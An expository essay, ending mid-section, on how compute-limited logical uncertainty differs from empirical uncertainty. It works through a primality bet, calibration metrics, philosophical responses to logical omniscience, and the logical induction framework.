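# Telling Compute-Limited Ignorance from Uncertainty About the World

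## Two ways of not knowing

A person or an AI system can lack an answer for two reasons. They may have enough information to determine the answer but not have worked it out yet, in which case they need to think longer. Or their information may fit more than one answer, in which case no amount of thinking will settle the question and they need to gather more information. A reasoner that confuses the two will waste effort on questions it can't settle with the information it has, or give up on ones it could.

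Three bets make the difference concrete.

- The number 999,999,999,989 is prime (only 1 and the number itself divide it).
- A coin in a sealed box shows heads.
- A slip of paper in a sealed box carries a number close to a trillion, and that number is prime.

Arithmetic alone can settle the prime bet, because the bet includes all the information needed. Arithmetic doesn't help with the coin, so someone has to open the box. To settle the bet about the slip, someone has to read the digits and then do the division.

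### Working the prime bet

Suppose someone wants an immediate estimate of the chance that 999,999,999,989 is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a trillion, ln N is about 27.6, so the chance is about 3.6%. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), recommends guessing 1/ln N for a large number before doing any divisibility tests.

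The last digit is 9, so the number is odd. Half the nearby numbers are odd, and they include all the primes, so the chance that this number is prime doubles to 7.2%. Adding up the digits gives 107, which 3 does not divide, so 3 does not divide the number either. That test rules out a third of the remaining candidates and no primes, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, to 10.9%.

Likewise, each further prime p that fails to divide the number multiplies the chance that it is prime by p/(p − 1). After all 168 primes below 1,000 have failed, the chance is about 45%. A composite number of this size must have a prime factor below a million. None of the 78,498 primes below a million divides this number, so it is prime.

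So the probability went from 3.6% to certainty without any new observation, because the digits were available from the start. The reasoner also could not have foreseen which way a test would move the probability. Before the test for 3, the probability had a one in three chance of dropping to zero and a two in three chance of rising to 10.9%, which average out to the 7.2% the reasoner already had.

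### Names for the two kinds

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program you know. You may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, or because you haven't worked out what the program does. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

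Doubt about the coin toss is *empirical uncertainty*, which means that our evidence is compatible with more than one answer, however long we think. Doubt about the digit is *compute-limited ignorance*, because our information already determines the answer but we haven't done the computation that would reveal it. Researchers who study this second condition formally call it *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what our beliefs imply or what a known computation will output.

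Standard probability theory does not allow for ignorance that comes from limited computation. By its laws, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a true statement of arithmetic follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain that 999,999,999,989 is prime, before doing a single division. Assigning it a probability of 3.6% breaks the rules, though it looks sensible. The theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

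This assumption affects much more than number theory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe. The agent has no empirical uncertainty, yet it can work out only very roughly what will happen. The same problem affects ordinary learning from evidence. To judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, one has to compute what the hypothesis predicts. A scientist whose theory is too hard to solve may therefore have decisive data without knowing it.

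### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" draw a different line

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently, into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that more data can't remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data or a better model would remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), gives the flip of a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no extra training data or context would let a language model predict the result with better than 50% accuracy.

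The uncertainty in all three bets is epistemic, even for the coin, because it has already landed in the box. In *Scientific American*'s *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter flips a coin, peeks at it, covers it up and asks for the probability of heads. Most people grudgingly repeat "50–50", but no randomness is left, only their ignorance, which Spiegelhalter classes as epistemic. The prime bet is epistemic because nothing about it was ever random, and the slip bet is epistemic once somebody has written the number down. A reasoner told only that its uncertainty is epistemic therefore still doesn't know whether to look in the box or start dividing.

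Taken literally, the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty leaves out compute-limited ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes the definition's most-cited form, in which epistemic uncertainty is what "can be explained away given enough data". Someone betting on whether 999,999,999,989 is prime already has all the data they need. Shannon entropy, the usual mathematical measure of uncertainty, also misses this kind of ignorance when it is calculated for an ideal reasoner. The digits allow only one answer, so the entropy is exactly zero, even though the person betting doesn't know what the answer is.

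Young's complaint is about data, not computing, but it helps here. Suppose a learner's training examples come from a region where labels are fair coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit, and it must predict a label in a second region, where the label equals the bit. Even a billion more training examples would teach the learner nothing about the bit, but one example from the second region would reveal it. Young concludes that calling uncertainty "reducible" requires saying what would reduce it. Young lists only ways of gathering observations, but computation can be added to the list. The prime bet then becomes uncertainty that 78,498 divisions remove without any observations.

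*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) comes closer than most work to making this distinction. It measures uncertainty in the predictions that a real learning method produces, rather than those an ideal reasoner would reach. But it splits that uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts according to how it would change with new data. The split leaves out how the uncertainty would change with more thought on the same data.

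The field also doesn't agree on what its two terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, tabulate seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the surviving hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of them. Specialists in computer simulation, by contrast, use separate terms for numerical error and for the uncertainty that comes from interpolating between cases they lacked the computing resources to simulate, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter on the methods.

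### What it would take to get the answer

For a reasoner deciding what to do next, the useful question is what would produce the answer, and at what price.

| Question | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is 999,999,999,989 prime? | A computation within reach | Dividing, or running a short program |
| What is the 10^100th digit of π? | A computation out of reach | Nothing at present; give each digit 10% |
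| Does the coin in the box show heads? | Evidence | Opening the box |
| Which club does Lionel Messi play for, if one's news stops in 2022? | A fact that others have recorded | Looking it up |

Whether an answer is within reach depends on who or what is doing the calculation. At a minute per division, a person with a pencil would need about 1,300 hours to try every prime below a million, while a laptop needs a fraction of a second. Better algorithms also bring more answers within reach. For example, some tests establish whether a number is prime without searching for its factors.

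The distant digit of π is as fixed as the sum of 2 and 2, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the resources to compute it in a reasonable time. This kind of example goes back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967. Not knowing the digit is still compute-limited ignorance by definition, but for the moment the right response is the same as for the coin: state the odds and move on. The right responses would differ only if the computing budget grew enormously or someone found a shortcut. Between the easy case and the hopeless one are questions where more computing might help, and for those a reasoner has to weigh the expected gain against the time and computing required (the *value of computation*).

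The football question is different. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. For the model, this is empirical uncertainty, since it can't learn of a later transfer by thinking longer about old newspapers. Yet nobody needs to run an experiment, because the answer has already been published. Some cases are harder to classify with language models. A fact may have appeared only once or twice in the training text and left a faint trace, making it unclear whether the model holds the fact but has trouble recalling it, or doesn't hold it at all.

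Sometimes only the person asking has the missing evidence, such as who had the binoculars in "She watched the man with binoculars." Kirchhof and colleagues observe that this uncertainty looks irreducible when a system must answer at once, but becomes reducible when the system can ask a clarifying question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue more generally that what counts as reducible depends on which experiments are available, and they count a clarifying question or a document search as an experiment. They complain that most work on reliability uses uncertainty only to decide when to reject an answer. *Abstention*, in the broad sense, covers both declining to answer and asking for more information. Neither is the right response to the prime bet, where the system should do the division.

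### How a language model thinks for longer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, and a pass involves roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A model that must immediately answer yes or no when asked whether 999,999,999,989 is prime can do far less computation than trial division requires. If it writes out reasoning before the answer, every extra token adds another pass. The model can also record intermediate results in the text, for example that dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, and then go on to 11.

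*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Most of it goes into generating this reasoning text, though a model can also produce several independent answers and compare them. A *thinking budget* limits the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models that reason better by using more test-time compute.

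*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) acknowledges that longer reasoning text tends to bring better benchmark results. It also cites an experiment in which even invalid reasoning text improved performance on certain tasks. The length of the text is therefore a poor measure of how much of the problem the model worked through, although it is a decent measure of how much computing the model did.

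Tools make the distinction a little harder to draw. A model is still computing when it runs a ten-line program to test for factors, but it is gathering evidence when it opens a news site. Both may look like the same sort of tool call in a log.

### Scoring stated confidence

Experiments on whether models know what they don't know rely on a few standard measures.

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster makes 100 claims at 70% confidence and 70 turn out true, the forecaster is calibrated at that level.

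*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the failure. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. A model that answers every question at 90% confidence and gets 75% right has an ECE of 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

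*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. If two true claims got 90% and 60% and two false ones got 70% and 20%, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. In tests of language models, the claims are usually the model's own answers, so AUROC measures whether the model is more confident when it is right.

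The bets show what these measures detect. Suppose several reasoners each judge thousands of random numbers near a trillion, stopping at different points, while another reasoner bets on coins in boxes.

| Reasoner | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 3.6% for every number | 0 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| Tests 2 and 3, then says 0% or 10.9% | 0 | 0.032 | 0.85 |
| Divides by every prime up to the square root | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
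| Says 50% for every coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All four are perfectly calibrated. Young makes a similar observation about the learner with the hidden bit, whose hedged prediction passes every calibration check even though the learner hasn't collected the example that would settle the bit. The number-testers' Brier scores improve as they divide more, but a Brier score also depends on how common primes are, so the coin bettor's 0.25 doesn't show that the bettor did too little work. The reasoner who says 3.6% every time has the same ECE and AUROC as the coin bettor, although some dividing would give that reasoner a perfect score and no amount of it would help the coin bettor.

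## Philosophical arguments about probability without logical omniscience

Suppose a bet pays $10 if a certain remote digit of π is a 7, and computing that digit would cost $50. A sensible person treats the ten possible digits as equally likely and pays up to $1 for the bet. This is a mistake under the standard theory of probability. Leonard Savage pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

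Savage, who made this criticism, was one of the theory's main architects. In the theory, a probability is a person's degree of confidence, subject to rules of consistency. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend those rules to allow for the effort of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

### How the axioms force certainty

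The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the axioms in a form that applies to sentences:

1. No sentence has a probability below 0.
2. Every logical truth has probability 1.
3. If two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The second axiom requires certainty about every logical truth, however long its proof. Together the axioms also imply that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, which is the law that ruled out 3.6% for the prime bet. Suppose that A implies B. Then A and not-B are incompatible, so the probability of "A or not-B" is P(A) + P(not-B). No probability can exceed 1, so P(A) is at most 1 − P(not-B). This equals P(B), because B and not-B are incompatible and "B or not-B" is a logical truth, so P(B) and P(not-B) add up to 1.

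Let A be the axioms of arithmetic plus a definition of π, and let B be the true statement about the remote digit. Under the theory, anyone certain of A must also be certain of B and assign probability zero to the other nine digits, so they can only price Savage's bet at $10 or $0.

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) asks whether it was irrational to be less confident of Fermat's Last Theorem than of the axioms of arithmetic before anyone had proved the theorem. Some doubt was reasonable even after a proof appeared, since the first one Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error.

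### The Dutch book argument

The traditional reason for obeying the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that someone who is 60% confident of a claim will buy or sell, for about 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone who is 60% confident of heads and 60% confident of tails on the same toss will buy both tickets for $1.20 and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

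The argument also seems to support logical omniscience. A person who gives 999,999,999,989 a 3.6% chance of being prime will sell, for 4 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime. It is prime, so the seller loses 96 cents in every possible world.

But the bookmaker in the coin case can profit without knowing anything about the coin, just from the customer's odds, which the customer could have added up. To profit in the prime case, the bookmaker must have done the division or been lucky. A bookmaker who has peeked into the box can also take 50 cents from anyone who gives the coin even odds, and nobody concludes from this that the customer was irrational.

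### Hacking's repair: what is possible as far as one knows

A "sure" loss is a loss in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting every world that is possible as far as the person knows. As Dogramaci describes the proposal, you have to be certain of a logical truth only when you know that it is one, and you have to add the probabilities of two claims only when you know that the claims exclude each other. Someone who hasn't done the divisions doesn't know that 999,999,999,989 is prime, so as far as they know, selling the ticket for 4 cents might earn them 4 cents.

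The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has since rebuilt the theory around this idea. Pettigrew calls a world *personally possible* if the person hasn't yet ruled it out by looking, remembering or reasoning, and then reruns the Dutch book argument using only those worlds. The resulting rule is weaker than the standard axioms and becomes stricter as the person reasons. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C in fact means "A or B".

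| What the person has worked out | True-false combinations left | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Nothing, so any three numbers from 0 to 1 will do |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

A newer defence of the axioms, the accuracy argument, can be treated the same way. It uses a score such as the Brier score, where lower is better, to show that anyone who breaks the axioms could have held other probabilities that would score better in every possible world. Giving the prime number a 3.6% chance of being prime scores 0.93, while certainty that it is prime scores a perfect 0. But if a world where the number is composite also counts as possible, certainty scores 1 there and 3.6% scores about 0.001. Neither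 forecast then scores better in every world, so the argument no longer rules out the 3.6%.

Dogramaci thinks the accuracy argument fails for a simpler reason, which is that an opinion can be accurate without being rational. For example, it would have been accurate but not rational to believe Fermat's theorem without knowing of any proof.

Dogramaci is also wary of making possibility too personal, and criticizes a similar proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which counts as possible whatever might be true from the person's own point of view. Under this proposal, a logic student who accepts every step of a proof but doubts its conclusion can always say that, for them, the conclusion might be false. Anyone else could say the same, so no one would ever break the rule. Pettigrew replies that ruling out a possibility and setting one's confidence are separate processes, and one can fail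 without the other. For example, a logic teacher who has derived a law a hundred times and still reports 50% confidence in it has broken the rule. That seems right for the teacher, but to apply the rule to anyone else we need an independent way to find out what they have ruled out.

Dogramaci's own version depends on what a person is *in a position* to know, so refusing to draw an easy conclusion doesn't excuse them. It applies only to claims the person is considering or ought to consider.

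None of these versions specifies what the odds should be before the reasoning is done. Hacking's rule permits someone who hasn't started dividing to give a probability of 3.6% for the prime, but it also permits 90%, so many foolish bettors avoid the charge of irrationality along with the sensible one.

### Good and Gaifman: odds that move with thought

The statistician I. J. Good started from the odds that people actually use, and called a probability "evolving", and later "dynamic", if it can change through thinking alone. Good's main example was chess. Both players can see the whole board and there are no dice, so with perfect play every position is already a win for one side or a draw, but players still need odds. Before analysing a sacrifice, a player might give it a 70% chance of winning, then look two moves deeper, find a good defence and drop to 40%, even though the board hasn't changed.

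The prime bet works the same way, with each division corresponding to a deeper look in chess. Chess also shows why these probabilities are useful. A player with limited time needs them to choose a move and to decide which line to analyse next. A theory that recognises only wins, draws and losses can't help with either decision.

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed building the limits on reasoning into the mathematics. A person works with a finite set of sentences, and an implication constrains the person's probabilities only if they can prove it using only those sentences. If the set covers division by 2 and 3 but no later divisions, the person can consistently assign a probability between 0 and 1 to the number being prime. Adding sentences makes more proofs possible and so tightens the constraints. Gaifman's reasoner is therefore perfectly logical within a small domain. This picture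 is more definite than Hacking's but possibly less realistic, because people don't draw every available conclusion even from a short list of sentences.

Starting at 3.6% is a judgment that can be wrong. This number is the largest prime below a trillion, which makes it a popular example, so someone who meets it in an essay about primes should probably start well above 3.6%. Garrabrant and colleagues later devised logical induction, a general procedure meant to produce good odds of this sort.

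### Garber's repair: logical facts as things to learn

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) approaches the problem from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists rightly took this as support for the theory. But a fact that everyone is already certain of can't raise the probability of anything under the usual rule for updating probabilities, because learning it again changes nothing.

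Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that the theory implies the shift. Garber also gives a probability to the sentence "H implies E", where H is the theory and E is the old observation. The person needn't know in advance whether that sentence is true.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a physicist gives H a 20% chance of being true. The physicist thinks that if H is true, there is a 60% chance it implies the observed shift, but if H is false, the chance is only 20%, since a false theory would have to get the shift right by luck. Out of 100 such theories, 12 would be true and imply the shift, and 16 would be false and imply it. On finding that H implies the shift, the physicist should raise their confidence from 20% to 12/28, or about 43%. The update follows the ordinary rule for evidence, although the physicist learned the result by calculation and not from a new observation.

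The rise depends on those assumed percentages. With different ones, learning that H implies E could leave confidence in H unchanged or even lower it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and can't solve the problem of old evidence, and that an orthodox solution was already available. If Howson is right, explaining why Mercury supports relativity doesn't require any logical learning. But Einstein's own confidence jumped that November, and a theory of rational confidence should address that.

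Garber's reasoner also knows a great deal of logic. It may be unsure what a theory of gravity implies, but it has to recognise every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", including some that are extremely hard to check.

### Doubts about using probability for mathematics at all

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They sort existing replies into two strategies, one of which is to relax the rule that probabilities must cover all logical combinations of the claims being considered. Gaifman does this with a finite set of sentences.

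The other strategy uses the Statistician's Stooge, a character of Good's who knows the full question and tells the statistician only part of it. For the prime bet, the Stooge could report that someone has picked a number close to a trillion and withhold the digits. The statistician can then say 3.6% without breaking any axiom, because on that information the number could be prime or composite. In effect, the Stooge has swapped the prime bet for the bet about the slip of paper in the sealed box, replacing mathematical doubt with empirical uncertainty. But we are normally supposed to use all the evidence we have, and here the statistician has arranged not to see the digits that settle the matter.

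Seidenfeld and colleagues suggest accepting that a person who is unsure about mathematics is inconsistent, and measuring the degree of inconsistency. Their *rate of incoherence* is roughly how much a bookmaker can make that person lose for certain, relative to the stakes. They offer it as a guide for personal uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

It is a legitimate way to keep the standard axioms, but it can mislead as a guide to how well someone is reasoning. Take 999,966,000,289, which is 999,983 squared. A person who tests it by dividing by the primes in order will raise their probability that it is prime from 3.6% to about 45% after 168 divisions, exactly as with the real prime. Its only prime factor is 999,983, the last of the 78,498 primes on the list. The claim that the number is prime is a logical falsehood throughout, so a ticket on it is worthless, yet this person would now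 pay 45 cents for one instead of 3.6. Their guaranteed loss has grown twelvefold through careful work. They also can't calculate that loss along the way, because doing so requires knowing whether the number is prime.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Several philosophers would keep logical omniscience as an ideal that people fall short of. David Christensen, whose arguments Dogramaci reports, compares two hikers. Kelly is confident that she is near a grizzly cub in the wild and that anyone near one is in danger, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger either, but she doesn't know there is a cub. Kelly has made a bad mistake in reasoning, while Cherry merely lacks information. Christensen argues that someone who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

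Dogramaci replies that Kelly's mistake is special because the conclusion is one step away and she has every reason to care about it. Most logical consequences are remote and pointless, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that filling one's head with them would be bad thinking.

Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal chess. Garry Kasparov fell short of perfect play without being a bad player, and similarly a good reasoner can fall short of omniscience. Dogramaci answers that a thinker, unlike a chess player who has to make a move, may decline to form an opinion. That answer is less convincing for Savage's bettor, who has to name a price much as the chess player has to move. But the ideal is no use to the bettor. Knowing that a perfect reasoner would be certain of the digit doesn't reveal which digit it is, and computing it would cost $50 for a $10 prize.

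Declan Smithies goes further in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, arguing that our ordinary judgments about who is rational support the demand for omniscience. Smithies holds that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, although people often can't use it. Dogramaci is open to this premise but doesn't think the demand for omniscience follows from it, since being entitled to believe something is different from being obliged to.

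Mattias Skipper raises a different problem in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*. Even a reasoner who never makes mistakes can receive evidence that it has made one. Suppose someone correctly finishes all 78,498 divisions, then hears from a reliable doctor that their coffee contained a drug that ruins people's arithmetic. Staying certain that the number is prime would be dogmatic. Skipper concludes that the demand for omniscience can conflict with the demand to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, and that the first should give way. Smithies and Christensen have both resisted this argument, but it is hard to deny for a reasoner that does make mistakes.

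### A difference in kind, or only in what to do next?

Garber thought it "on the face of it, absurd" to treat logical and empirical knowledge differently. In a passage that Michael Titelbaum quotes in *In Defense of Right Reason*, Garber says that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing an ordinary fact like the number of volumes in the Library of Congress. Anyone can find the prime, 1,000,003, by division, but finding the number of volumes requires information from the library.

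Pettigrew's theory fits this attitude well. In this theory, a proof and an observation both eliminate possibilities, and confidence then changes by the same rules. Thinking is an experiment whose result the thinker doesn't yet know, and the prime and the coin differ only in which experiment would settle them. Pettigrew does recover one asymmetry between logical and empirical knowledge. A being that could reason without effort ought to be logically omniscient, because effortless information is always worth having, but it needn't know every empirical fact, because observing would still take effort. The asymmetry would disappear if observing were effortless too.

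The argument for a difference in kind rests on what a reasoner's knowledge rules out, not on prices. If a reasoner learns nothing new but can think for as long as it likes, its confidence that 999,999,999,989 is prime can end up only at 100%, because "composite" contradicts the digits it has had from the start. Its confidence that a coin shows heads stays at 50%, because heads and tails are both consistent with everything it knows. Supposing that the number is composite leads to a contradiction within 78,498 divisions, but supposing that the coin shows tails never does.

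This argument seems right, and nothing in Hacking, Garber or Pettigrew refutes it. Their accounts concern how someone should bet and learn before discovering the contradiction. At that stage an impossible answer and a possible one can deserve the same odds. But the odds don't change what follows from the information, and a reasoner that has only its odds can't tell whether the information already settles the question.

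The difference in kind between mathematical and empirical uncertainty applies more neatly to questions than to states of mind. In Skipper's example, the person with the doctored coffee is unsure of a mathematical result because of a fact about the coffee, and could reduce the doubt by repeating the division or having a blood test. Similarly, a reader who suspects that a number is prime because essays tend to use primes as examples is using observation to answer an arithmetical question.

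Memory lapses are also hard to classify. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue already has the information but can't recover it by proving anything. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) observes that standard Bayesian theory treats everything in the mind as instantly accessible. Schwarz would like a more realistic model that doesn't depend on how a particular mind stores information, but isn't sure one exists. If none does, what counts as "thinking longer" will differ between a person and a language model, and perhaps between language models.

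A reasoner can apply the test to itself more easily in some cases than in others. In the prime example, anyone who understands the question knows that the digits fix the answer, even without knowing what it is. A detective with a thick file of clues may not know whether they single out one culprit, because that is itself a question about what the file implies. The detective may have to solve the case to find out that they do, or construct two complete stories that both fit the clues to find out that they don't.

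## Theorems about reasoners that assign probabilities before they have proofs

Hacking's rule lets someone who hasn't started dividing assign almost any probability to 999,999,999,989 being prime. Since 2015, researchers have tried to specify which probabilities a reasoner should assign before it has a proof, and have designed algorithms that provably arrive at them. Their theorems also partly answer, at least for mathematics, the question of whether such a reasoner can tell that it only needs to compute more.

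### The Benford test

In many lists of numbers, far more entries start with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the share that start with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 (3, 9, 27, 81 and so on) provably follow this law.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues built a test from a sequence of powers of 3 that quickly become too large to compute. An early number in the sequence is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. The researchers doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit. An algorithm with limited running time has to give a probability that the nth number starts with a 1, and it passes if its answers approach 30.1% as n grows.

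A programmer could pass the test by typing 30.1% into the code. The goal was an algorithm that would find the right figure by itself, for any sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. A sequence meets this description if every program that can pick out sentences from it within the time limit satisfies a bound. Among the first m sentences the program picks, the share of true ones must stay within c·k·√(log log m)/√m of the coin's bias, where k is the program's length in bits and c is a constant. Real coin tosses stay within such a bound with probability 1. Nobody has proved that the first digits of these towers do, but the conjecture is reasonable.

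Their algorithm roughly works by finding a simply described class of similar sentences, counting how many of those it has had time to settle were true, and choosing a probability that no other simple selection contradicts. Its probabilities also approach 100% for provable sentences and 0% for refutable ones. But Garrabrant and colleagues couldn't say whether they converge for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so the algorithm can't help much with telling the two sorts of ignorance apart.

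### A market in mathematical claims

A year later, Garrabrant and colleagues filled that gap with *logical induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market.

The market runs alongside a slow *deductive process*, a program that adds theorems to a list each day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, including those not on the list. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.

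*Traders* are programs that read the prices and place orders. They must be *efficiently computable*, meaning the time a trader takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Their orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise, given a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents", a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, and trading could not settle at any price.

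A trader's profit is hard to measure while most of its shares are in unsettled sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out by elementary logic. A trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

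Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, as far as the list shows, could be worthless. On day 10 it owns ten shares worth $10 that cost $5, and every later day adds another 50 cents of profit. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeded $4.50 and its profit grows without limit.

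To prevent this, the algorithm simulates the traders before it posts any prices. Each day it adds more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, caps how much each can lose, and combines their orders as if they were a single firm. It then finds prices at which the firm has essentially nothing to gain. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because orders change smoothly with prices. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so these prices prevent every trader from exploiting it. For example, the firm includes the trader that keeps buying "1 + 1 = 2". That trader would keep profiting if the price stayed at 50 cents, so the price has to rise towards $1.

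Traders can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove that A or B is true but settle neither one, and the market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true. Prices must therefore come to fit the logical relations between sentences, even when the axioms never settle the sentences.

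The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument. It avoids the argument's worst feature, which is that losing once to a bookmaker who has secretly done the divisions counts as being exploited. Under the criterion, a trader exploits the reasoner only if its winnings grow without limit and it uses only efficient calculations.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their main results from this one requirement. Several are relevant to the difference between needing more computation and needing more observations.

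A provable sentence's price can be close to $1 long before its proof is found. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists. Each input has its own proof, obtained by running the program and recording every step, but that might take longer than the age of the universe. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept dipping below 99 cents, a trader could buy at each dip, wait for the proof and make at least a cent each time. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The result holds for any sequence of provable sentences that an efficient program can write out, however long the proofs.

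The price of each sentence also converges. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high without end. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with every theorem at $1. So logical omniscience correctly describes a logical inductor in the limit of endless thinking, though it is an absurd demand on a reasoner that has just started.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. The price can't fall to zero in the limit because a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but if the price kept falling towards zero, it would collect unlimited shares, each of which could still be worth $1 because the axioms don't refute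 the sentence. The same argument in reverse shows that the limiting price can't be $1.

In this market, a new symbol that appears in none of the axioms can represent the coin in the sealed box. No proof will settle the sentence "the coin shows heads", so its price stays strictly between $0 and $1 until somebody adds the result as an axiom.

Finally, the axioms settle some sentences that still look random to the market. A sequence of such sentences is *pseudorandom* for a logical inductor if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the sequence where true sentences are more common or less common than in the whole. The inductor learns to price these sentences at the overall frequency of true ones. For example, if there is no shortcut for predicting a sequence of extremely remote digits of π, it will price "this digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for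 those digits. Real coin tosses meet the same definition with probability 1, and cryptographers design pseudorandom generators to imitate them.

| Sentence | Price while the inductor is working | Limiting price |
|---|---|---|
| One of an easily listed sequence of theorems | Near $1, often long before the proof | $1 |
| "This remote digit of π is a 7" | About 10 cents | 0 or $1 |
| A sentence that the axioms leave open | Could be anything | Strictly between 0 and $1 |

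### Separate in the limit, mixed up before it

In the limit, a sentence's price is $0 or $1 if the axioms settle it and somewhere in between if they don't. Anyone who could see the limiting price would know whether more computing could ever have produced the answer.

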